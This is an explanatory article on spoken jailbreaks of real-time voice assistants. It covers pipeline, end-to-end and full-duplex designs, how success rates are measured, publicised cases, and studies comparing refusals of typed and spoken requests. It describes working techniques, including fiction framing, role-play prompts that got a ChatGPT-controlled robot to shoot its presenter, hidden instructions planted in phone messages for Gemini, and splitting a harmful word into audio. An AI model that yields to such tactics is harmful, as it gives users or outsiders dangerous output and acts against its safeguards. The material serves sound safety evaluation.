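# Spoken jailbreaks of real-time voice assistants

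## What is a spoken jailbreak?

A spoken jailbreak is speech meant to make a voice assistant, such as ChatGPT Voice or Google's Gemini Live, do something its rules forbid. The speaker might wrap the request in a story, plead, shout, put on an accent or talk over the assistant. Some speakers change language, mix languages (code-switching), or pick a low-resource language, one with little training data for speech or for safety. Often the speaker wants something a text model would refuse too, such as instructions for a crime. But a voice assistant can also do harm that a text model can't, such as imitating a real person's voice, singing a protected song, identifying a speaker by voice, or guessing a speaker's traits from the way they sound.

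Many people could attempt a spoken jailbreak. OpenAI says more than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (July 2026) in the newsletter The Batch.

A spoken jailbreak is defined mainly by the attacker's equipment, which is a microphone or an audio interface through which a program can send recordings. The speech can come from a person, or it can be synthetic speech, which a computer makes from text. The attacker can't see or change the model's internals, and learns only from its responses. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by where they act: the words, the speech delivery, the sound wave, or the model's internal representations. Spoken jailbreaks work through the words and the speech delivery, meaning pitch, loudness, speed, emotion and voice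 quality.

Spoken jailbreaks do not include computer-optimised sound, in which a program gradually adjusts a waveform until the target model complies, producing a result no speaker could reproduce. They also exclude mass random alteration. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the speed, pitch, volume and background sound of each recorded request up to 7,200 times, and counted a success if any version worked.

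### One request, three designs

A man might ask a voice assistant how to get into his neighbour's locked car. He laughs halfway through, he has a strong accent, and a friend in the room adds a remark. The developer's design determines how much of this reaches the part of the system that decides on an answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* compares three designs.

The oldest design is the transcription pipeline, a chain of speech recogniser, text model and speech synthesiser. The system first has to detect that the man has finished speaking. Traditional systems waited for roughly 300 milliseconds of silence, according to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The recogniser then transcribes the words, and most of the information is lost at this step. The transcript leaves out the laugh and the accent, and it may include the friend's remark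 without marking it as someone else's. The recogniser can also mishear words. In an example from *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), "a mountie" in a question was transcribed as "Amante", which removed the clue that the answer was in Canada.

The text model then reads the request much as if the man had typed it, and writes a reply for the synthesiser to read aloud. It can't make the synthesiser laugh or sing. Despite these losses, the chained design gives the developer a written record whenever one model passes text to the next. OpenAI recommends it to developers who want, for instance, to store the transcript or run policy checks before the text model responds.

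ChatGPT's first voice mode was a pipeline of this kind, and it took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which handled sound within a single network, responded in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at best, close to the pace of human conversation. These figures are now dated, but the gain in speed explains why developers were willing to give up the intermediate transcript.

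An end-to-end speech model, the kind GPT-4o introduced to ChatGPT, takes in sound without first transcribing it, so tone and accent can affect its answer. The speaker's words and laughter go in together with any other voices nearby. Because a language model can't read a raw waveform, a converter first turns the sound into numbers, either discrete units called tokens or continuous vectors. As Lu and colleagues explain, early speech tokens preserved what someone said but lost most of the information about who said it and how. A later generation, which engineers borrowed from audio compression, reproduced the sound well but carried meaning poorly. Newer converters try to keep both. Mimi, the converter in the French laboratory Kyutai's model Moshi, cuts speech into 12.5 frames a second and describes each frame with eight tokens, so ten seconds of speech becomes 1,000 tokens. The first token in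 each frame mostly carries meaning, and the other seven carry sound.

Getting the laugh into the model doesn't guarantee that the model does anything with it. Billa makes this precise with a quantity that he calls the acoustic surplus:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer to the task, and I measures how much information one gives about another. The surplus is close to zero for a trivia question, since the transcript contains everything needed to answer it, but should be well above zero for sarcasm. Billa compared end-to-end models with pipelines built on the same underlying text model, so that differences wouldn't just reflect a better text model. On sorting news stories by topic, the open model Ultravox agreed with its matching pipeline almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), and when both were wrong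 they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Another open model, Qwen2-Audio, diverged more from its pipeline. On recognising emotion in television dialogue, where the sound ought to help, all three open end-to-end models did worse than a pipeline that had only the transcript. None of these tasks involved harmful requests, and the models are no longer new, but the results show that a model can receive a tone of voice and still behave as if it had only a transcript.

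With GPT-4o and its relatives, the user and the model took turns speaking, although a service such as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) could handle an interruption automatically. A full-duplex model is a speech model that listens while it speaks. The Batch compares it to a telephone call, as opposed to a walkie-talkie. If the man laughs again during the answer, corrects himself or talks over it, the model receives that sound while it is still replying. This design therefore keeps the relative timing of the two voices, which the other two designs tend to discard. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early open model of this type, and in July 2026 OpenAI made its full-duplex GPT-Live models the default in ChatGPT. Many times a second, GPT-Live chooses whether to talk, wait, interrupt, murmur "mhmm" or call a tool. A request no longer has one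 clear end, so there is no obvious moment to check it (what an attacker can do by interrupting is covered later).

In practice the three designs overlap. "Full-duplex" describes a system's behavior, which different internal designs can produce. Lu and colleagues found systems that control when to speak through a separate module, through a small predictor that reads the language model's internal state, or within the token stream itself. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) cites a pipeline with full-duplex control added. GPT-Live passes harder questions to GPT-5.5, a separate reasoning model, and keeps talking while it waits. Calling an assistant "end-to-end" or "full-duplex" therefore only partly describes how it works, and isn't enough to determine which design is safer.

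### What the speaker has to get past

The man with the car question probably gets a refusal, which could have several sources. One is refusal training, in which developers give the model harmful requests paired with the responses they want, usually polite refusals, and adjust the model until it produces such responses on its own. The finished model has a learned tendency to refuse, not a list of banned topics, and a jailbreak is an attempt to find a form of the request that doesn't trigger that tendency.

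A system prompt is a written instruction that the developer places before the conversation. It takes almost no effort to add, but not every voice model can use one. In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) tested four open full-duplex models. They gave two of them, PersonaPlex and PersonaPlex-RL, a short instruction to refuse anything harmful, dangerous, illegal or unethical. The other two ran without a system prompt because FLM-Audio's released interface doesn't accept one and BayLing-Duplex stopped working properly when given one.

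Output filters are separate programs that inspect what the model produces and can block it. Many systems also inspect the user's input. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both sides during the conversation. If they detect something unsafe, the system can steer or cut off the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. Providers also restrict how a model may sound. OpenAI limited GPT-4o from the start to a selection of preset voices, which are voices the provider has approved for its model.

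All of these can also lead to over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. The ten open audio models that Feng and colleagues tested refused an average of 17% of 100 harmless spoken requests, even without extra protection. A model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak, so a low jailbreak success rate alone is weak evidence that a defence is good.

### How testers decide that an attempt worked

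Success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, that end in a harmful answer. Papers usually shorten "attack success rate" to ASR, which also commonly stands for "automatic speech recognition". In this field, both meanings often appear on the same page.

A test starts from a set of harmful requests, nearly always written for text models. Roh and colleagues took 520 from the AdvBench collection and 200 from HarmBench, and had a computer speak them. *JALMBench* (2025) starts from 246 requests. Human recordings are rarer. For *RedVox* (2026), Savoldi, Papi and colleagues had 52 researchers record requests in five languages, and half of the researchers did not agree to have their voices released publicly.

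The choice of test requests can skew a jailbreak result. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found that some were ordinary questions about how to do well on dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activity clearly called for something OpenAI's policy banned. A helpful answer to a dating question is harmless but still raises the jailbreak success rate. In contrast, OpenAI built its voice tests for GPT-Live around cases that its earlier voice models handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how the product performs in everyday use.

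Next, someone has to label the answers. Human labeling is the standard, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes a shortcut used in early studies, which counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't open with a stock refusal phrase. By that test, a model that rambled uselessly would count as jailbroken. Most current studies use a judge model, a language model that labels answers as safe or harmful.

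Two labels may be too few for speech. Savoldi and colleagues used four: safe, controversial, unsafe, and safe by accident, meaning the answer was harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. Of the responses from GPT-realtime-2, an OpenAI voice model, 9.9% were safe by accident. A later version that understood speech better might give harmful answers to some of those requests. The team's judge model, GPT-5.5, matched human labels fairly well on a sample of 250. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, it got 0.89 when it only had to separate safe answers from the rest, and 0.79 when "controversial" was a separate label.

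Judge errors don't cancel out. If a system's true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a tester should expect to record is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Mu compared six judging methods on English text answers with human labels, and the best of them, JADES, wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attempts in one of two datasets. Suppose a judge with that error rate catches nine in ten of the harmful answers, and the true success rate is 10%. The recorded rate comes out at about 14%, and more than a third of the recorded successes never happened.

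Another problem with voice models is that the judge usually works from a transcript rather than the audio. Roh and colleagues transcribed every spoken answer and gave the transcript to a text classifier. This is reasonable for instructions about breaking into cars, but it would miss an imitation of a real person, because a transcript doesn't record how a voice sounds.

### One try or six

Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful requests to a voice assistant, and 10 of them get a harmful answer on a single try. The tester then tries each request six times, and 25 get a harmful answer at least once. The success rate is 10% if an attacker gets one attempt, and 25% if they can hang up and call again for up to six attempts.

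If a request has probability p of working on one try, the chance that it works at least once in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p were 10% for every request, about 47% of requests would work at least once in six tries. The figure in the example is much lower because real requests differ in how likely they are to work. If 75 of 100 requests never worked and the other 25 worked 40% of the time, one round would yield 10 successes, and about 24 requests would work at least once in six rounds. So a tester can't calculate the six-try figure from the one-try average and has to measure it.

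With enough tries, almost anything looks like an effective jailbreak. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues review one method whose inventors collected 392 answers per request, then compared it with a rival that got one. They also put the same 160 requests to Llama 2, an older text model, 50 times each, with no jailbreak but with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88% with about 50 tries, though under a slightly different judge.

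Success rates for spoken jailbreaks are also hard to compare when studies count different numbers of attempts. Feng and colleagues report a success rate of 37.6% for harmful requests retold as fiction and 45.8% for a search across accents, emotions, ages and other features of synthetic speech. The first figure is based on one version of each request and the second on the best of 20, so the gap doesn't show that delivery works better than storytelling. Roh and colleagues ran everything three times and averaged the results, so theirs is a one-try rate. If they had counted a request as successful when any of the three runs succeeded, their rates would have been at least as high, and almost certainly higher.

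Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, an assistant that never gives a harmful answer would still have a measured jailbreak success rate of 30% after six tries per request. Hughes and colleagues, who allowed thousands of tries, reviewed every flagged answer by hand.

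## What have users got live voice modes to do?

People who jailbreak a voice assistant at home seldom count their attempts. They post the clips in which it worked, and news sites write about them. Most of the public record consists of these clips, starting with ones of ChatGPT.

### From the demonstration to the duet

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o and its new voice mode on 13 May 2024. In excerpts broadcast by the radio station WVXU (2024), the voice laughed and teased a presenter about his job interview. About four hours after the launch, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o, but it was typed rather than spoken. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, it got GPT-4o to produce explicit song lyrics, among other things. When VentureBeat asked which models were hardest to jailbreak, Pliny's examples included ones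 that accept only voice. This is plausible because the typed jailbreak relied on unusual symbols and layout that can't be spoken.

OpenAI had planned to give the voice mode to a small group of subscribers in late June, but announced that it needed another month. In the statement, reprinted in 9to5Google's *ChatGPT's upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed*, it said it was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", but didn't specify which content. It said it was also working on the user experience and on infrastructure for millions of users.

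Users probably got ChatGPT's voice mode to sing. The first testers got access around the end of July, and OpenAI had instructed their version not to sing because it worried that the model might reproduce copyrighted recordings, according to a passage from the company's safety report quoted in programmer Simon Willison's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Even then, the instruction didn't always work. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new voice mode can bark like a dog* describes a clip in which ChatGPT tried to sing as a frog, a cat and a dog, with mixed results.

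Paying subscribers began to get ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on 24 September 2024. VentureBeat's *OpenAI finally brings humanlike ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* reported that it offered nine preset voices and that, according to OpenAI, outside testers who together spoke 45 languages had tried the model first. Subscribers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and four other countries had to wait, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*.

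Two days later a software architect named AJ Smith posted a video in which he played the guitar and sang the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby", and ChatGPT joined in. The fullest account is an Ars Technica article that Creative Collaboration republished as *Man tricks OpenAI's voice bot into duet of The Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby"* (2024). According to a leak, the assistant's system prompt included an instruction not to sing or hum. Smith had proposed a game in which he would play four common pop chords and the assistant would call out songs that fitted them. After a couple of songs it started singing along. Its voice wavered, but it roughly followed the tune of the opening line, then seemed to guess the rest.

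Smith told Ars Technica that he hadn't asked it to sing. If so, this was hardly a jailbreak in the strict sense, because he wasn't trying to break a rule. The assistant broke the rule during a game in which every earlier step was allowed. The way these models learn is a plausible explanation. The non-profit CivAI, which builds demonstrations of AI risks, points out in *How we made AI "Fever Dreams"* that a voice model learns to predict the next sound from material that includes a lot of television and online video. When a man is singing over a guitar, more singing is a likely next sound, and a single line in the system prompt has to outweigh that. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked whether this happened with Smith.

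The evidence is one video and Smith's description of an earlier session that he didn't record, so it seems to have happened at least twice. There is no count of the sessions in which it didn't. Other people's results suggest that how the user asked mattered. Ars Technica's journalists got a tuneful "Happy Birthday" after some coaxing, whereas Beebom's *I Tried Out ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* reports that plain requests for a song, an opera and a rhyme were refused.

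### The rap

Pliny's clip appeared on 27 September, the day after Smith's. In it, ChatGPT raps "WAP", a sexually explicit song by Cardi B and Megan Thee Stallion, in what Pliny described as the style of the rapper Nicki Minaj. According to Pliny, this required the model to change the apparent race of its voice, impersonate a public figure, sing, swear, moan, make sound effects and give out copyrighted lyrics.

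That list comes from the person who made the clip, and some of the items on it may not have broken any rules. The leaked system prompt did cover singing and sound effects, but changing accent was allowed. A month later, Willison got the same voice mode to play a pelican that spoke Spanish with a Russian accent (*ChatGPT advanced voice mode can attempt Spanish with a Russian accent*, 2024). It's also unclear how close the performance came to impersonation, which would depend on whether listeners could mistake it for Minaj. Futurism described it as a crude imitation of a Black accent, and took the mention of Minaj to be a mistake about who had recorded the song.

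Pliny's method is less clear than Smith's. Futurism guessed that it was crafty prompting, but said it couldn't be sure and asked Pliny to explain. So the clip doesn't establish that speech alone caused the jailbreak. It also doesn't show how many attempts failed, and Pliny had told VentureBeat that getting an old jailbreak to work again usually took a few retries or a change of wording.

Neither Ars Technica nor Futurism reported a response from OpenAI to these clips. In late October, Willison wrote that the voice mode might refuse to sing unless the user jailbroke it, so evidently the rule against singing was still in place and users could still get around it.

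### Later cases, and products that allow it

Several of the voice stories that spread in the following months involved no jailbreak. In January 2025 an engineer who calls himself STS 3D showed a motorised rifle that aimed and fired, apparently with blanks, when he spoke to it. He had built it with OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets developers put OpenAI's voice models into their own products. The model obeyed at once, and the video shows no refusal. He did break OpenAI's usage policy, which forbids customers to develop or use weapons with its services. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* that OpenAI told Futurism it had found the violation itself and ordered him to stop.

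A month later Elon Musk's company xAI added a voice mode to its chatbot Grok 3, with a choice of personalities that included "Unhinged" and an adults-only "Sexy". The AI researcher Riley Goodside kept interrupting the unhinged one and asking it to yell louder, until it screamed for 30 seconds, insulted him and hung up. The scream would have broken ChatGPT's instruction against sound effects, but Grok's unhinged personality was meant to behave this way, as the title of TechRadar's *Grok 3's voice mode is unhinged, and that's the point* indicates. heise online's *Grok 3 offers voice mode especially for phone sex and conspiracy stories* found few apparent safety measures, so a jailbreaker would have little to bypass.

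Meta's chatbots are harder to classify. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of April 2025, preserved in the AI Incident Database, Meta had paid actors including Judi Dench, Kristen Bell and John Cena for the use of their voices, and had assured them that it would keep those voices out of sexually explicit conversations. The newspaper's reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months, some while posing as teenagers. They found that bots, including ones with the celebrity voices, would take part in sexual role-play with users who had said they were minors. But the *Journal* also reported that Meta had made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play, according to 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio*. Meta had therefore broken its promise to the actors, but it's less certain that the testers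 had got the bots to break a rule Meta had given them. Meta dismissed the tests as "so manufactured", but it sharply limited explicit audio in the licensed voices while the investigation was under way.

A clearer case is the conversational Darth Vader that Epic Games added to its game *Fortnite* on 16 May 2025. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his lines, and an ElevenLabs synthesiser spoke them in a recreation of the late James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's permission. Players got him to swear within the hour. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite's AI Darth Vader Has Only Been Live For An Hour* describes an exchange in which a player swore while asking about food, and Vader repeated the words before scolding the player for vulgarity. This suggests that a check on the attitude of the reply would have missed the problem, while a check on its words would have caught it.

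Epic told the news site Kotaku that it had put out a fix within 30 minutes. Clips of homophobic remarks followed, and Epic answered some of them individually. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes one public reply, in which Epic explained that Vader had been responding to a prompt about carcinogens and that it had changed the game so that he shouldn't answer that way again. Epic's replies make this evidence better than it was for the ChatGPT clips, because a company has little reason to repair something that a player faked, but they cover only some of the clips. In *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, GamesRadar+ couldn't tell how players had obtained one slur or whether someone had edited the recording. Players could also type to Vader, so a clip of him speaking doesn't prove that he was responding to speech.

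In December 2025 the YouTube channel InsideAI put ChatGPT in charge of a walking robot with a BB gun. The presenter, Jason Howell, asked it to shoot him, then threatened to switch off all AI unless it did. It refused each time, saying that its safety features absolutely prevented it from harming him. When he then asked it to play a role, it shot him in the chest. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* gives the exchange in full. Because the refusals come first, viewers can see which kind of request worked after the others failed. But this is one scene in a video made to entertain, and a human helped to pass commands to the robot. The model's claim about its safety features is also poor evidence of what rules it had, since a language model can describe safeguards that don't exist.

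For a voice game, CivAI's staff combined requests that were each acceptable and turned up the randomness of the model's output until it lapsed into gibberish, scraps of music and sometimes an imitation of the player's own voice. OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o would have prohibited the music and the imitation, although CivAI wasn't aiming for either in particular. To get the model talking normally again, players sometimes told it, falsely, that its instructions had changed. In one of the few public accounts that mention what didn't work, CivAI reports that this old trick usually failed as a jailbreak but did produce a refusal in plain English.

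In all these cases the user took part knowingly. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by the security company SafeBreach, describes an attack in which the user is the victim. An outsider sends a phone message with hidden instructions, and when Google's Gemini voice assistant reads out the notifications, it adds a question, either in a foreign language or inside a link that it doesn't read aloud. The user then says "yes" to something harmless and unknowingly agrees to open the windows at home. SafeBreach reported the attack to Google in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that it had dealt with the problem.

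Well-documented public jailbreaks of Google's Gemini Live and of GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, are hard to find. The GPT-Live clips that spread in the first days after its release showed it making mistakes, not breaking its rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* features one by a man known as Husk, in which GPT-Live bungled a simple request.

### From clips to rates

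A genuine clip proves that a failure can happen. It can refute a claim that an assistant never sings, and a developer can use it to work out what to repair, as Epic did. Genuine clips may become easier to verify. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI began adding a watermark to supported GPT-Live audio, which its public checking tool can detect, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The watermark could help confirm that the voice came from OpenAI's system, but it can't show what the user said beforehand or how many recordings the user threw away.

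Because those recordings are missing, clips can't show how common a failure is. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 150 million weekly voice and dictation users got it to sing something forbidden, that would make 150 possible clips a week, enough to give the impression that anyone can do it. The lack of GPT-Live clips is just as hard to interpret, since the safeguards may be better or people may no longer think a singing chatbot is worth posting. The older clips don't settle the matter, because ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026, as Willison noted in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

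Clips also give a skewed idea of what goes wrong, since people share what is funny or shocking, and few would post a long conversation that ends in a subtle failure. During development, OpenAI had testers attack GPT-Live without the surrounding filters. Based on the early results, it concentrated on sexual content, self-harm and users' emotional reliance on the model. The model already complied with OpenAI's policy on impersonation, the subject of Pliny's clip. OpenAI also built a test from recordings that users of the older voice mode had agreed to share. It found that these often contained long conversations and persistent attempts to steer the model towards unsafe answers, and that the resulting failures could be subtle.

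Companies can measure things about their assistants' use that the public can't, but they choose what to measure. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* reported Meta's response to the *Journal*, which was that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, or one in 5,000. This figure doesn't show whether many teenagers each received one such response or a few received hundreds, or how often teenagers who tried to get one succeeded.

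## Do refusals learned from text hold in speech?

A tester can put the same harmful requests to a voice model in both text and speech and count how often it refuses each, which clips don't show. Developers have spent years teaching text models to refuse, and most voice models are text models with audio parts attached. If those refusals also work in speech, speaking a request gives little advantage over typing it. For plain requests in English, several recent models refuse about as often in speech as in text. Some open models gave more harmful answers to speech, although the way researchers built their tests explains part of the difference.

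### One language model behind two inputs

A typical end-to-end speech model turns sound into numbers using an audio encoder and a small network called the projector, which puts the encoder's output into the form that the language model uses for words. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train such a model. They first train the encoder and projector while leaving the language model unchanged, so the audio parts have to produce output that it can already process. Then they train everything together. A spoken request should therefore reach the later layers in much the same form as a typed one, and get the same refusal.

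Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested whether refusals really depend on the shared part. They took 588 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same subject, and had a computer read them all aloud. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards refusing by looking at the scores it gave to possible first words of its answer:

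G = log Σ exp(z_refuse) − log Σ exp(z_comply)

Here z is the model's score for a word. The first sum covers words that tend to open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and the second covers words that tend to open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A positive G means the model is more likely to start with a refusal. Foo and Lee calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests at each of several places in the model. They then deleted that difference and checked whether G fell.

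In the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85 for harmful requests in categories that hadn't contributed to the calculation. Deleting the difference at layer 16 of the language model's 28 layers lowered G by 7.10, to just below zero. Deleting it at the projector lowered G by 0.013. When Foo and Lee calculated the difference from typed requests only and deleted it while the model processed speech, they got 99% of the effect. In four other speech models, the effect was also largest in the middle or later layers of the language model.

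This is good evidence for a shared refusal mechanism, but it has limits. The harmful requests were natural commands while the harmless ones came from templates, so part of the difference came from phrasing. With naturally worded harmless questions, the effect at layer 16 shrank to 1.79, still far more than the 0.03 at layer 8. Changing the likely first word also doesn't always change the answer. The deletion turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, but none in another model, DeSTA2.5-Audio. All the speech was also synthetic.

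Voice models built on the same language model can differ in how often they refuse harmful spoken requests. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 both build on the text model Qwen2.5-7B, yet in Foo and Lee's tests Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful spoken request and Audio Flamingo 3 refused 68%. Foo and Lee left out a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused so rarely. What developers do when they add the audio parts evidently matters a great deal.

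Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical version of the argument. If the internal states that speech produces resemble those that text produces, the chance of a harmful answer can't differ much between the two:

|P(harmful | speech) − P(harmful | text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

The quantity δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical, as they would be with error-free transcription. Once δ reaches 2, the right-hand side reaches 1 and the formula no longer rules anything out.

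For one family of written jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-Omni, Chen and colleagues estimated δ at 0.02, which allows a gap of at most 0.10 between the harmfulness scores for typed and spoken versions. The measured gap was 0.09, with scores of 0.84 for typed jailbreaks and 0.75 for spoken ones. The "curse" in their title is that the formula covers jailbreaks as well as refusals. A model that treats speech just like text should refuse plain harmful requests in both, but the same jailbreaks should also work in both.

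The estimate of δ is less certain than the formula. To make the calculation manageable, the team compressed each internal state to 15 numbers. Compression can hide differences but can't create them, so the true δ may be larger. A large δ also doesn't indicate whether speech is safer or more dangerous than text.

### Where speech can fall outside the training

Refusal training mostly uses typed requests, so a model learns to refuse in the internal states those requests produce. If speech produces different states, the model may not refuse the same request when it is spoken. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, found signs of this in Qwen-Audio, an early open model. They plotted its internal states for 350 harmful questions and 350 harmless counterparts. For example, they paired a question about manufacturing drugs with one about preventing their manufacture. The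 harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but were mixed together when spoken. In the model's successor, Qwen2-Audio, the two groups stayed separate in speech, but the gap between them was narrower than in text.

Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they are only suggestive, but a retraining experiment supports them. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) reports the same mixing in Qwen-Audio and describes further training that rearranged the internal states of three Qwen models. The models became safer, while over-refusal rose by only 0.88% on average. This suggests the mixing was at least part of the problem.

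How the encoder connects to the language model may also affect how often a model refuses. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output on without compressing it, and its speech and text states overlap. Audio Flamingo 3 puts a two-layer projector between the encoder and the language model. This fits the difference in the two models' refusal rates, but the evidence is weak because there are only two models and they were also trained differently.

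A simpler way for a model to lose refusals is for them to be damaged while training the model to process audio. Yang and colleagues put typed questions to Qwen-7B-Chat, the text model they say both Qwen audio models were built from, and gave it five tries at each. It answered 8% of them harmfully at least once. The two audio models did so for 20% and 21%, again with typed questions and no sound, so some of their refusals had been lost even without spoken input.

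### Two opposite results from 2024

OpenAI published the first prominent comparison in its *GPT-4o System Card* in August 2024. The company converted its existing text safety tests to speech with its own synthesiser, played them to GPT-4o, and had an automatic classifier label transcripts of the replies. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech. It avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech. An appendix gives higher figures for avoiding unsafe answers, 99% in text and 100% in speech. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained in text carried over to speech.

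OpenAI had good access to the model but tested it under easy conditions, using synthetic speech that it acknowledged might not represent the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real use. The two-point difference in the main result is large in proportion, because unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%, although the appendix shows no such rise.

Two months later Yang and colleagues reported the opposite for open models. They put the 350 harmful questions to five models in three forms. The first was the plain typed question. The second was a typed message that described the question as the content of a recording and asked for detailed steps. In the third, a synthetic voice asked the question and a typed message asked for detailed steps. A judge model, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers. The table gives the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer in five tries, averaged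 over three runs.

| Model | Typed question | Typed, asking for steps | Spoken, with typed request for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 69% success rate for the open models, is the average of the first four numbers in the last column. That rate is for five tries, and the average for a single try was 51%. It also combines the effects of speech and of asking for detailed steps. Across the four open models, the average rate rose from 30% to 52% when the typed version asked for steps, and then to 69% with speech. More than half of the increase therefore came from the change in wording.

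In an appendix, Yang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of speech by testing Qwen2-Audio, which can accept a recording with no typed message. With the recording alone, 25.4% of the questions got a harmful answer at least once, only 4.5 points more than with the plain typed version. The typed request for steps therefore seems to have caused most of the increase in harmful answers, perhaps because it led the model to follow instructions before it had assessed the question.

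We can learn little from the two SALMONN models about whether refusals carry over, because they build on Vicuna, a text model that never had safety training. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly everything in all three forms. Yang and colleagues suggest that Google trained it on several kinds of input from the start, and note that it also had a safety filter, but they couldn't separate the two explanations. They found a weakness in it when they put the harmful word in a recording and the rest of the question in a typed prompt. When the recording spelled the word aloud, they got harmful answers to 71% of 50 questions at least once in five tries, compared with 27% when they typed everything. An attacker with only a microphone couldn't split a question this way, but the result shows that refusing a complete harmful question is easier than recognising one that arrives in pieces.

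### RedVox

Developers' documentation rarely helps settle the question. Savoldi and colleagues, who built the RedVox test, reviewed the papers and documentation for 38 instruction-following speech models, including four proprietary ones. Only 11 releases documented a safety evaluation and the languages it covered, and only three of the 38 (8%) went beyond English. The broadest evaluation, for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, covered eight languages using data that Microsoft hasn't released.

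RedVox covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Its requests come from two existing text collections. One supplied 350 requests about crime, drugs, weapons, sexual content and self-harm, and the other supplied 181 stereotypes about groups such as women or the rich. Volunteers worked through all of these in English and about half of them in each of the other languages. They turned each one into two kinds of test:

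- For the spoken version, a volunteer read the harmful part aloud and typed a short follow-up. Someone might say that he wants to open an illegal gambling parlour, then type a request for advice.
- For the irrelevant-audio version, the volunteer typed the whole request, and the team paired it with six seconds of silence, ambient noise or background chatter.

The team also ran the typed requests with no audio as a baseline. The published results use the 3,414 entries that volunteers agreed to release, and the models rank in almost the same order on the full set of 6,118. The judge model used the four labels described earlier. "Controversial" covers borderline answers, such as advice about weapons that would be legal in some countries.

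Each model got one try at each entry. The percentages below are rounded down to whole numbers.

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, other languages (lowest to highest) | Controversial, all languages | Safe by accident, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | under 1 | 1–2 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 | 2–4 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1–5 | 13 | under 1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1 | 2–5 | 7 | 1 |
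| Gemma 4 | 2 | 6–8 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5 | 12–19 | 13 | 3 |
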